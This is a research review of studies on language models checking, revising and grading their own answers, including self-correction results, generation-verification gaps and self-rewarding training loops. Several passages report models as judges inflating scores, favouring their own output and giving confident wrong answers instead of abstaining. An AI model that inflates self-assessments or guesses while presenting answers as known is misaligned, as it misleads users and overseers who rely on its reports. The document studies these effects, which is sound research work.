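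### What a second pass does now

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models in June 2026 with no tools, labels or outside feedback. One task was SAT, which means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the multiple-choice questions from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), which are expert-level. The figures are percent accuracy before and after one revision.

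| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
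| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The Gemini Pro model was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except on HLE, where it was the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

The SAT results contradict the older view that prompting alone cannot produce real self-correction. Every model improved, and none changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 percent of the problems. Within BBEH, too, revision helped more on subtasks whose answers were easier to check (correlation of 0.65).

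The HLE gains are less impressive. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite began with 16.5 percent right, and revision made about half of those answers wrong, a loss of 8.5 points. Its score rose only because it had so many wrong answers to change. At scores this low, some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with voting over extra samples. In 2023, that comparison had removed much of the apparent benefit of debate.

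Strong models have less to gain, and their remaining errors may be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do. The table's underlying counts only partly support this. On BBEH's open questions, Gemini Pro fixed about 9 percent of its wrong answers, while the other four models fixed 14 to 24 percent. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini Pro fixed a quarter, about the same share as Flash Lite.

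*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026), a wider survey of open models, found more harm. It covered 29 models and three tasks. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on grade-school maths and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations). Zhang also tried five wordings of the request to revise with 11 models on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least.

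Reviewing their own answers helped some models trained for reasoning, but not all. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on the maths problems, correcting 48.1 percent of its wrong answers and changing 4.2 percent of its right ones to wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started with 1,220 of 1,319 right, corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 right ones to wrong.

Zhang also tried to predict from the first answer whether a revision was worth making. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8 percent with its first answers, 72.3 percent when it always revised, and 86.0 percent when a small trained classifier decided whether to use the revision. On Corr2Cause, the classifier left Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B at 56.1 percent, while always revising raised it to 83.7 percent. These results are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm that every classifier was tested on data not used to develop it.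 The classifiers also learned from correct answers, so deciding whether to trust a revision still depended on outside information about correctness.

### Gains that were only changes in format

Some of the corrections these experiments count may have nothing to do with reasoning. A program usually extracts the final answer from a model's text, and it marks the response wrong if the model runs out of space before stating one. If the revision then states the correct answer, the program records a correction, even if the model had already reached that answer the first time. Conversely, a harmless review can appear to introduce an error if the revision runs out of space before restating a correct answer.

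Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy after revision by whether the grading program could read both answers, only the revised one, or only the original. Only the part where it could read both can reflect a change of answer. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion weights and Gemma-4-12B, with extended reasoning turned off. In the 12 tests with a meaningful share of unreadable answers, format effects outweighed real changes. The same models could appear to gain or lose from revision on the same tasks, depending on whether the prompt left enough room for an answer.

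A check that forced readable answers out of working the models had already written closed a median of 71 percent of the gap between the apparent effect and the effect among readable answers. In five further small tests on two much larger models, revision seemed to add up to 27.5 points, but the part due to changed answers was zero. The two smallest Qwen models did change their answers, often for the worse.

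There is reason to doubt the largest maths gain in Zhang's study, where revision raised Llama-3.1-8B from 17.4 to 43.0 percent. Zhang counted missing answers as wrong, and 17.4 percent is far below what the older Llama-2 scored on these problems in Huang and colleagues' test. Token limits also affected the result for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, since 650 of its 1,319 first attempts reached the limit before the model finished reasoning.

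Correctness has to be measured directly, not inferred from how much the text changes. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran ten rounds of self-critique on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without outside checks, the average edit distance (the amount of text changed between successive versions) fell by 55 percent from the early to the late rounds. DeVilling interprets this as reasoning that has stopped making progress. But a model that has found the right answer should also stop rewriting it, and the prompt favoured smaller edits by telling the models to add no new information.

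The paper gives no figures for accuracy in arithmetic and code, reporting only that it "remained stable or declined slightly". Of the 144 runs, 72 had no outside check, and only 36 of those 72 were arithmetic or code. In the other 72, one outside check after round three increased the amount of rewriting by 28 percent, which does not establish that the answers got better. The study provides evidence that edits get smaller as critique is repeated, but only weak evidence about the quality of the answers.

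Translation gives a clearer case of refinement improving wording more than substance. Chen and colleagues' survey describes a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, in which refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently.

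## Is judging an answer easier than producing it?

A closed loop can improve a model only if the model's judgments separate its good answers from its bad ones. People usually expect this to work because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, even if solving it took much longer.

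Many tasks have no such shortcut. A model without sources can check that a treaty dates from 1648 only if it knows the date, in which case it could have given the date itself. An argument in prose can be as hard to follow as to write, because the reader has to work out why each step holds.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* raises a more general objection. The claim that checking is easier comes from complexity theory, which compares how much work algorithms need to do. The paper argues that this comparison is irrelevant to language models to the extent that they work by approximate retrieval, recalling text similar to what they have seen. A model that had seen thousands of solved sudokus but few checked ones might even be worse at checking than at solving. Whether judging is easier therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

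### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap for this purpose. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of model f's answers. A judge g scores each answer, and a rule turns the score into a weight. The simplest rule gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives a reweighted version of f. Then

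gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f).

When f and g are the same model, the gap is what one round of self-judging could add before any training takes place.

Their illustration uses a problem in which Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. The model gives five answers, three of which reach the correct $10. One treats 50 minutes as half an hour and gets $6, and another makes the same mistake but adds an invented $2 bonus and gets $8. The judge accepts two of the correct answers and the $8 answer, and rejects the other two. Two of the three accepted answers are right, so filtering raises accuracy from 60 to 66.7 percent, a gap of 6.7 points. A perfect judge would have produced a gap of 40 points.

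A model that is already 99 percent accurate can gain at most one point, so the gap makes any judge of a strong model look feeble. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement and averages over questions:

relative gap = average of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

In the babysitting example it is 6.7/40, or about 17 percent.

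A judge doesn't have to be very good to produce a gap. If it accepts a share t of the right answers and a share s of the wrong ones, and accuracy starts at a, then accuracy after filtering is

at / (at + (1 − a)s),

which is higher than a whenever t is greater than s. (In the example, t is two thirds and s is one half.) Revision was much less forgiving, because a bad revision replaces the only answer there is, while a filter that rejects a right answer usually leaves others in the pool.

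The formula also shows why a judge's accuracy can be misleading. If 90 percent of a model's answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is correct 90 percent of the time, but the gap is zero.

### Model size, judges and tasks

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They sampled 128 answers to each question and one verdict on each answer. They tried three ways of judging. In multiple choice, the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" is the score. In reasoned judging, the model explains its reasoning before giving a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs, and the winners meet in the next round.

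The smallest models gained little or nothing from judging themselves. Song and colleagues report gaps of zero or below for nearly every method with Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 at half a billion weights and Llama-2 at 7 billion, which slightly overstates their results, since those on GSM8K include gaps of 3.4 points for the small Qwen-2 and 2.2 for Llama-2 with multiple choice. Among larger models, the relative gap from reasoned scores grew with pretraining computation, while the absolute gap showed no such trend. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation, so each doubling would add about the same amount.

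They also let models of different sizes judge one another. The table gives the gap in percentage points for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K when the judges give reasoned scores from 1 to 10. Sizes are in billions of weights.

| Model answering | Judge: 0.5 | Judge: 1.5 | Judge: 7 | Judge: 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7 | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
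| 72 | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

By judging answers, the largest model could raise the smallest model's accuracy by 21.6 points but its own by only 2.3. When the smallest model judged the largest model's answers, accuracy fell. Models with at least 1.5 billion weights gained between 2 and 3 points from judging their own answers, as a model does when it learns from its own verdicts. Larger models are better judges, but their mistakes are harder to detect, and here the two effects roughly cancelled out.

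On factual questions, the gap between judging an answer and producing one almost disappeared. Qwen-2 models of different sizes answered between 6.5 and 41.5 percent of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and none gained as much as one percentage point from judging its own answers.

Results on sudoku were less predictable. On 288 4×4 puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8 percent, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17.0 points. The three smaller models gained nothing, although checking such a grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contains plenty of checked maths solutions but few checked sudokus. If so, an easily checked task helps a model only once the model has learned how to check it.

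In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar division across 37 open models and nine benchmarks. Maths, sudoku and SAT problems were easier to check, relative to how hard they were to solve, than questions about science, social science or common sense, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

### What happened when the loop repeated

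Song and colleagues then trained Qwen-1.5 models on the GSM8K answers the models had accepted, and repeated the process for three rounds. When the models gave reasoning with their yes-or-no verdicts, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. The rate was similar for models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights.

With multiple choice, the gap was close to zero after one round, although it had started larger than with reasoned verdicts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the initial gap averaged 7.4 points with multiple choice and 4.1 with reasoned verdicts. But the multiple-choice gap varied much more from question to question, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points against 6.2. One round of multiple choice pushed the answers to many questions towards all right or all wrong, which left a second round little to select from.

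The samples also became less varied. Pass@k rose from round to round for small k, meaning the model was more often right within a few tries, but it fell for large k, up to 128. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge failed to recognise rare correct answers and that training then removed them.

Some of the improvement in accuracy was unrelated to judging. After the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap predicted, because training had taught them to format their answers the way the grading program expected.

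A single model can act as several partly independent judges if it is prompted in different ways. For Qwen-1.5 with 7 billion weights, correlations between the verdicts from different prompts ranged from 0.18 to 0.39. An appendix to the preprint *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports a gap of 9.0 percent when an answer had to pass both multiple choice and a reasoned yes-or-no verdict, compared with 7.5 percent for multiple choice alone and 4.0 percent for the reasoned verdict alone. Combining judges helps only if each is informative. For the 14-billion model, multiple choice had a gap of −6.1 percent, and adding the reasoned verdict improved it only to −5.7 percent.

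### Recognising a fact before recalling it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that a model can partly know a fact, whereas the trivia result suggests that it either knows the fact or doesn't. They fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. During training, every model learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before it could produce the right answer itself. The gap usually closed with enough training, but it opened again when training continued on unrelated facts, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

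Commercial models showed the same pattern on real events. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor check figures for the least-covered events, and could do both for the best-covered ones. For events with coverage in between, they could check a figure they couldn't recall.

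This qualifies the trivia result but doesn't overturn it. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested candidate answers that they supplied, half of them wrong. In a closed loop, the model generates the candidates itself, so the wrong ones are answers it already rates as plausible. The right answer also has to appear among the samples before a judge can pick it, which will rarely happen if the model recognises a fact but almost never produces it.

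Recognition also failed when facts changed. After Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones, so as judges they couldn't tell an outdated answer from a current one.

### Finding the right answer among eight

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested how well newer models choose among their own answers to 86 AIME competition problems. The answers are whole numbers, so grading is exact. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer in eight samples on 54.7 percent of the problems, but when it had to choose one of the eight, it chose a right one on 41.9 percent.

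Jain also reports that this recovered 36 percent of the available headroom, the difference between typical single-sample accuracy and pass@8. That is enough to work out the single-sample accuracy, p:

(41.9 − p) / (54.7 − p) = 0.36, so p ≈ 34.7 percent.

The model's judgment therefore added about 7 points, roughly a third of the 20 that a perfect judge would have added by choosing from the same samples.

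GPT-5.4-mini had a right answer available on 47 problems and chose one on 36. It missed the right answer on the other 11, or 23 percent. With so few problems, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 14 to 37 percent, so the shortfall is clear but its size is uncertain.

Other conclusions in the study have even less support. A stronger judge from another model family raised the selection score by 3.5 points, or three problems, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, or two problems. The direction agrees with Song and colleagues' table, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. Jain also concludes that the shortfall widens as models get better at generating answers, but this is based on only two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, which is too few to establish a trend. Gemini in fact recovered a larger share of its headroom, 43 percent.

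A more elaborate selection procedure lost far fewer right answers. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), candidate answers compete in pairs. With candidates from GPT-5.2, the tournament failed to select an available right answer on 1.3 percent of AIME problems and 1.1 percent of problems from HMMT, a harder competition. On 57 percent of the HMMT problems, no candidate was right, so better judgment would hardly have helped and the model would have had to produce better candidates.

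The comparison with Jain's result is loose, because the models and procedures differ, and picking a right answer is easy when most of the candidates are right. The tournament was also much less reliable on another dataset, where it chose a right answer on 15.3 percent of problems and a wrong answer on 12.7 percent even though a right one was available. It therefore failed on almost half of the problems where it could have succeeded.

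In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had earlier compared how well models choose among their own answers with how well they generate answers, and found that they were not reliably better at choosing.

### When solver and judge make the same mistake

Blind spots shared by the solver and the judge, like the missing change in the oranges problem, can cancel most of the benefit of filtering. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are right and the judge accepts 90 percent of those. If it also accepts 30 percent of the wrong answers, 82 percent of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 80 percent of the wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes as the solver, only 63 percent of the accepted answers are right.

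Lu and colleagues compared judges by their relation to the solver. They measured what they call verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy. To confirm that it predicts real improvement, they took 144 pairs of solver and judge and sampled answers until the judge accepted one, up to ten times. Models gained least from judging themselves, somewhat more from a judge in the same family, and most from a judge in another family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

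They also found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. This is a correlation across pairs of models, so it doesn't prove that the similarity causes the leniency.

For the newest families in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, self-judging added almost nothing. This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap grows with pretraining, but they studied older base models, and the older families in Lu and colleagues' data also gained more from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem. Words such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If so, the same model has already checked for and missed any error left in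 its final answer.

The explanation is plausible, but counting words probably overstates how much checking the models do, since *First Try Matters* found that most reflections in reasoning models confirm the first answer. Self-judgment can still help some of these models. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B gained 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME after training on its own answers, filtered by its own verdicts. However, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes weak checking as a persistent problem in models that are good at generating solutions.

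A model can also miss its own errors because they are hard to see. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models judge individual steps of difficult open-ended maths. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9 percent of its own correct work, compared with a low of 85.1 percent for GPT-5's, and it caught errors least often in its own work. But GPT-5 also caught errors least often in Gemini's work, so Gemini missed its own errors at least partly because they were hard for another model to spot too.

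### Preference for one's own answers

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output more highly than the quality justifies. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that found judges also overrate output from models in their own family and from models that behave similarly. One line of work links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A judge may favour text that it would have been likely to write.

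A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, which makes the bias hard to measure. Restricting the test to wrong answers doesn't fully solve this. Questions that a model gets wrong tend to be hard for it, so its verdicts on them are noisy, and it will sometimes favour its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline to account for this, counting as self-preference only how much more strongly a judge favours its own wrong answer than a wrong answer to the same question from another model of similar ability.

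The result also depends on what researchers measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judged one another's answers to medical questions, and every judge showed some self-preference in its rankings. One GPT model, Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7 percent of its competitors, yet its scores showed the most negative bias of any judge towards its own answers. This can happen if Terra scores the other models even more harshly. Qwen 3.5 122B was among the most generous in scoring itself, but its answers were so weak that it ranked them above only 30.2 percent of the competition.

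In a closed loop, the model wrote every candidate, so a uniform bonus for its own work doesn't change which candidate wins. The bonus does matter when the judge accepts every answer above a fixed score. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the most common score models gave their own answers was 10 out of 10. If the perplexity explanation is right, loops have a different problem, because a judge that favours expected text will favour the model's most typical answers, including its typical mistakes.

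### Knowing when not to answer

A model can also judge its own knowledge before it answers, by declining a question it would get wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions. It defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, not among all its answers. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 50 percent.

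At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59 percent and GPT-6.2 Sol 55 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so it knew a great deal but still usually guessed when it didn't know. Claude Fable 5.2 seems to behave similarly. It got 79 percent right, and its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67. That implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of around 57 percent.

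Google's models guessed much less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that, at high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 percent of questions right with a hallucination rate of 11 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon got 48 percent right with a rate of 4 percent. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) had already shown that a model can answer more questions correctly than another and still guess more. GPT-5 got 39 percent right with a hallucination rate of 81 percent, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 percent right with a rate of 26 percent.

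The test measures both self-knowledge and willingness to abstain, so a high rate doesn't prove that a model is unaware of its ignorance. The model may know it is probably wrong and guess anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded guessing. A low rate alone proves little, since a model that declined every question would score zero. A low rate is more informative when the model also gets many answers right. Argon's figures imply about 48 right answers and 2 wrong ones per 100 questions, which a model could hardly achieve without some ability to tell what it knows.

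This doesn't contradict the finding that self-judging adds almost nothing on trivia. Argon has to tell questions it can answer from questions it can't, while the generation-verification gap depends on telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. A model that recognises that it doesn't know a date can leave the question out of its training data, but it still needs another source for the date.

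## What happens when a model grades its own training data?

A judge that can tell a model's better answers from its worse ones can also choose what the model trains on next. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used this idea in a repeated training loop in which one model both wrote and graded the answers. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers more often after each round. Most later experiments found that the gains shrank after a few rounds, and some found that accuracy fell.

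### The recipe

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, on two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The first set had 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. The second had 1,630 examples of grading, each with a short justification and a score out of five. A model wrote these grades, and the researchers kept the ones that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The result was the first model, M1.

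Each round of self-rewarding then has four steps.

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts that resemble the seed instructions.
2. The model in training samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, and the average becomes the score. The grading instructions add up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
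4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the model on the pairs.

If the four answers score 4.7, 4.0, 3.3 and 3.0, the model trains on only the first and last. DPO uses only which answer scored higher, so a pair that scored 4.0 and 3.7 counts as much as one that scored 4.7 and 3.0. The first round used 3,964 pairs to produce M2, and the second used 6,942 to produce M3. Adding only highly graded answers to the fine-tuning data did not help, so the lower-scoring answers were necessary.

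The process relied on outside input from people, who supplied the seed answers and rankings, and from Claude 2, another company's model, which compared versions of the model being trained to decide when to stop.

### What the win rates measured

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. M1's win rate was 9.94 percent, M2's was 15.38 percent and M3's was 20.44 percent. Yuan and colleagues count these as three iterations, but M1 had received only the seed training, so the gain came from two rounds of self-rewarding. M3 scored higher than Claude 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, both long superseded.

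These numbers reflect GPT-4's preferences. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote them, and ranked the models in the same order. But the average answer grew with each successive model, from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Judges tend to favor longer answers, so length may explain part of the gain, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

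The win rate did not improve on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic prompts. Accuracy did not generally improve on tests with fixed correct answers either. On GSM8K's word problems, it fell from 60.3 percent for M1 to 59.3 for M2 and 57.7 for M3. Between M1 and M3, it fell from 57.5 to 53.1 percent on a set of school science questions and stayed at about 69 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew. They also note that the Open Assistant prompts contained little reasoning, so the experiment was a weak test of whether self-grading can improve maths.

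Self-rewarding made the model a slightly better judge. Without grading examples, the model ordered pairs of answers as people had in 65.1 percent of cases. Seed grading data based on human rankings raised this to 78.7 percent, and two rounds of self-rewarding raised it to 81.7 percent. The human rankings therefore improved agreement more than four times as much as self-rewarding did.

### Training the judge as well

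The original loop trains the model only on answers, so any improvement in its grading is a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adds training for the judge. The model grades each answer 11 times, and the method picks the answer whose grades vary most. The same model then acts as a "meta-judge", which compares the written judgments of that answer in pairs and picks the one it rates more accurate. The best and worst judgments form a DPO pair, just as the best and worst answers do.

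Wu and colleagues also tried to stop answers from getting longer. They chose the shortest of the answers that scored close to the top as the winner, and the longest of those close to the bottom as the loser. They added the same length control to ordinary self-rewarding and ran both methods for four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval figures below are length-controlled, which means they are statistically corrected for the evaluator's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard is a set of more difficult user questions. A GPT-4 model judged the answers on both tests.

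| Round | AlpacaEval, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47 | 25.47 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| 1 | 26.93 | 27.85 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 30.38 | 32.66 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| 3 | 34.87 | 35.45 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| 4 | 35.49 | 39.44 | 27.3 | 29.1 |

Self-rewarding had almost stopped improving by the fourth round, while meta-rewarding gained another four points on AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard differences are less certain because each score has a margin of error of about two points.

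Whether the judge got better is less clear. In one test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 then compared the two. After four rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the meta-rewarding judge 64.50 percent of the time and with the self-rewarding judge 64.44 percent. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled in advance, the meta-rewarding judge agreed with those labels 57.4 percent of the time, the self-rewarding judge 53.0 percent, and the original Llama model 56.0 percent. The meta-rewarding judge therefore matched GPT-4 on only two or three more pairs than the original model did.

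### Score inflation

When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge initially preferred the one with the higher score 63.04 percent of the time. After one round of training, it did so 97.68 percent of the time, and training on its choices taught the judge to give higher scores. When two judgments gave the same score, the meta-judge chose whichever came first 87.75 percent of the time, up from 47.79 percent. Wu and colleagues trained the judge in only the first two rounds and report that the bias toward the first position prevented further improvement in the third.

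The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five over two rounds, even though the answers, all from the original Llama model, did not change.

Higher grades do no harm by themselves, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. They cause trouble when scores reach the maximum. Suppose four answers deserve 3.0, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.8, and the judge adds a point to each but can't go above five. The scores become 4.0, 4.6, 5.0 and 5.0, so the best answer ties with the second best. In the experiment, the judge partly avoided this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, even though its instructions allowed only whole numbers.

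A judge can also be too generous from the start. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a prompted Qwen2.5-7B model graded a planning model's reasoning during reinforcement learning and gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples. Because nearly all the grades were the same, they provided almost no guidance. Half of the reward came from running the resulting programs, but scores on programming tests still changed little. HumanEval fell from 68.9 to 67.1 percent, and MBPP rose from 58.0 to 58.8 percent.

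Adding another level of judging leaves the same kinds of bias in place. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), lists shared biases, cost and sensitivity to prompt wording as unsolved problems. It cites work by Ma and colleagues in which meta-judges were about as consistent under bias tests as single judges, though they showed modestly less position bias.

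### When the best and worst answers become alike

Self-rewarding can also weaken because the answers the judge compares become more alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the winning and losing answers in each. The gap between their scores shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar. Both answers come from the same model, so training that improves its best answers improves its worst ones too. Training also tends to make a model's answers less varied.

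The mathematics of DPO shows why this matters. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, training moves the weights in proportion to

β(1 − σ(r)) × (∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)).

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and ∇log π is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. r measures how much more the model favours the winner than its reference copy does, σ converts r to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. If the two answers are nearly the same, almost the same change in the weights raises the probability of each, so the two terms nearly cancel and the model learns very little from the pair.

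Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the difference in brackets is at most C times the distance between the model's representations of the two answers. But C depends on the pair of answers, so the proof guarantees that the signal vanishes only if C stays bounded as the answers converge. In their experiment, the signal weakened but did not disappear, and the model kept improving. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 11.0 percent after the first round, then 15.7, 17.1 and 19.7 percent.

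Their remedy adds the original fine-tuned model as a source of losing answers. It and the current model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all 14. The worst of the 14 becomes the loser, and the current model's best answer becomes the winner. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the winner, it becomes the new winner. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

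Each round of this method involves two training runs, so two rounds were compared with four of ordinary self-rewarding. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the method's AlpacaEval win rate was 29.44 percent, against 19.69 for ordinary self-rewarding. Nearly all of this gain came from the old losing answers, since a version without the future model reached 29.06 percent after four rounds. The advantage was larger for Qwen2.5-7B (35.90 against 18.14 percent) but almost disappeared for Llama 3.1 70B (33.66 against 32.91).

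The ordinary self-rewarding loop was still improving a model with 70 billion parameters in the fourth round. The model's Arena-Hard score rose from 13.0 before self-rewarding to 26.2, 29.2, 34.8 and 38.9 over four rounds. Wu and colleagues' model, with 8 billion parameters, nearly stopped improving in its fourth round, so larger models may reach that point later.

The temporal method helped much less on tests with correct answers. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.0 percent before self-rewarding, 55.0 percent after the ordinary loop and 56.3 percent after the temporal one. On HumanEval, the temporal version solved about four more of the 164 problems than the ordinary one.

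Length also remained a problem. In one version of the experiment, where a separate model, AutoJ-13B, did the grading, the second round of the temporal method raised the plain win rate from 31.3 to 35.4 percent but lowered the length-controlled rate from 26.6 to 19.9 percent.

### Scoring the models on correct answers

Two variants of self-rewarding used correct answers as their main test. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, addressed the problem that DPO treats every pair as a clear preference, even when the two answers are about equally good. Their method has both the current model and the previous round's model rank five answers to each prompt. It then calculates C, the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order. Five answers make ten pairs, so agreement on eight of them gives a C of 0.8. The method averages C over all prompts and trains on

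C × (DPO loss) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss with winner and loser swapped).

If the two models always agree, this is ordinary DPO. If C is 0.5, training pushes the model to treat the two answers as equally good.

CREAM ranks answers using an intrinsic reward, based on how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training, instead of written grades. The researchers chose this because written grades made their small models worse from the first round. However, rewards based on confidence over-reward confident mistakes, as Tan, Yuan and colleagues found in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025).

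The table gives Llama 3's average accuracy, in percent, on five tests of science, common sense and maths. Both columns use this probability-based reward.

| Stage | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| After seed training | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| Round 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 |
| Round 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 |
| Round 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 |
| Round 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 |
| Round 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 |

The ordinary loop peaked after one round and then lost more than 12 points, while CREAM peaked after three rounds and declined only slightly. CREAM's prompts included questions from the training sets of the same five tests, without the answers, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

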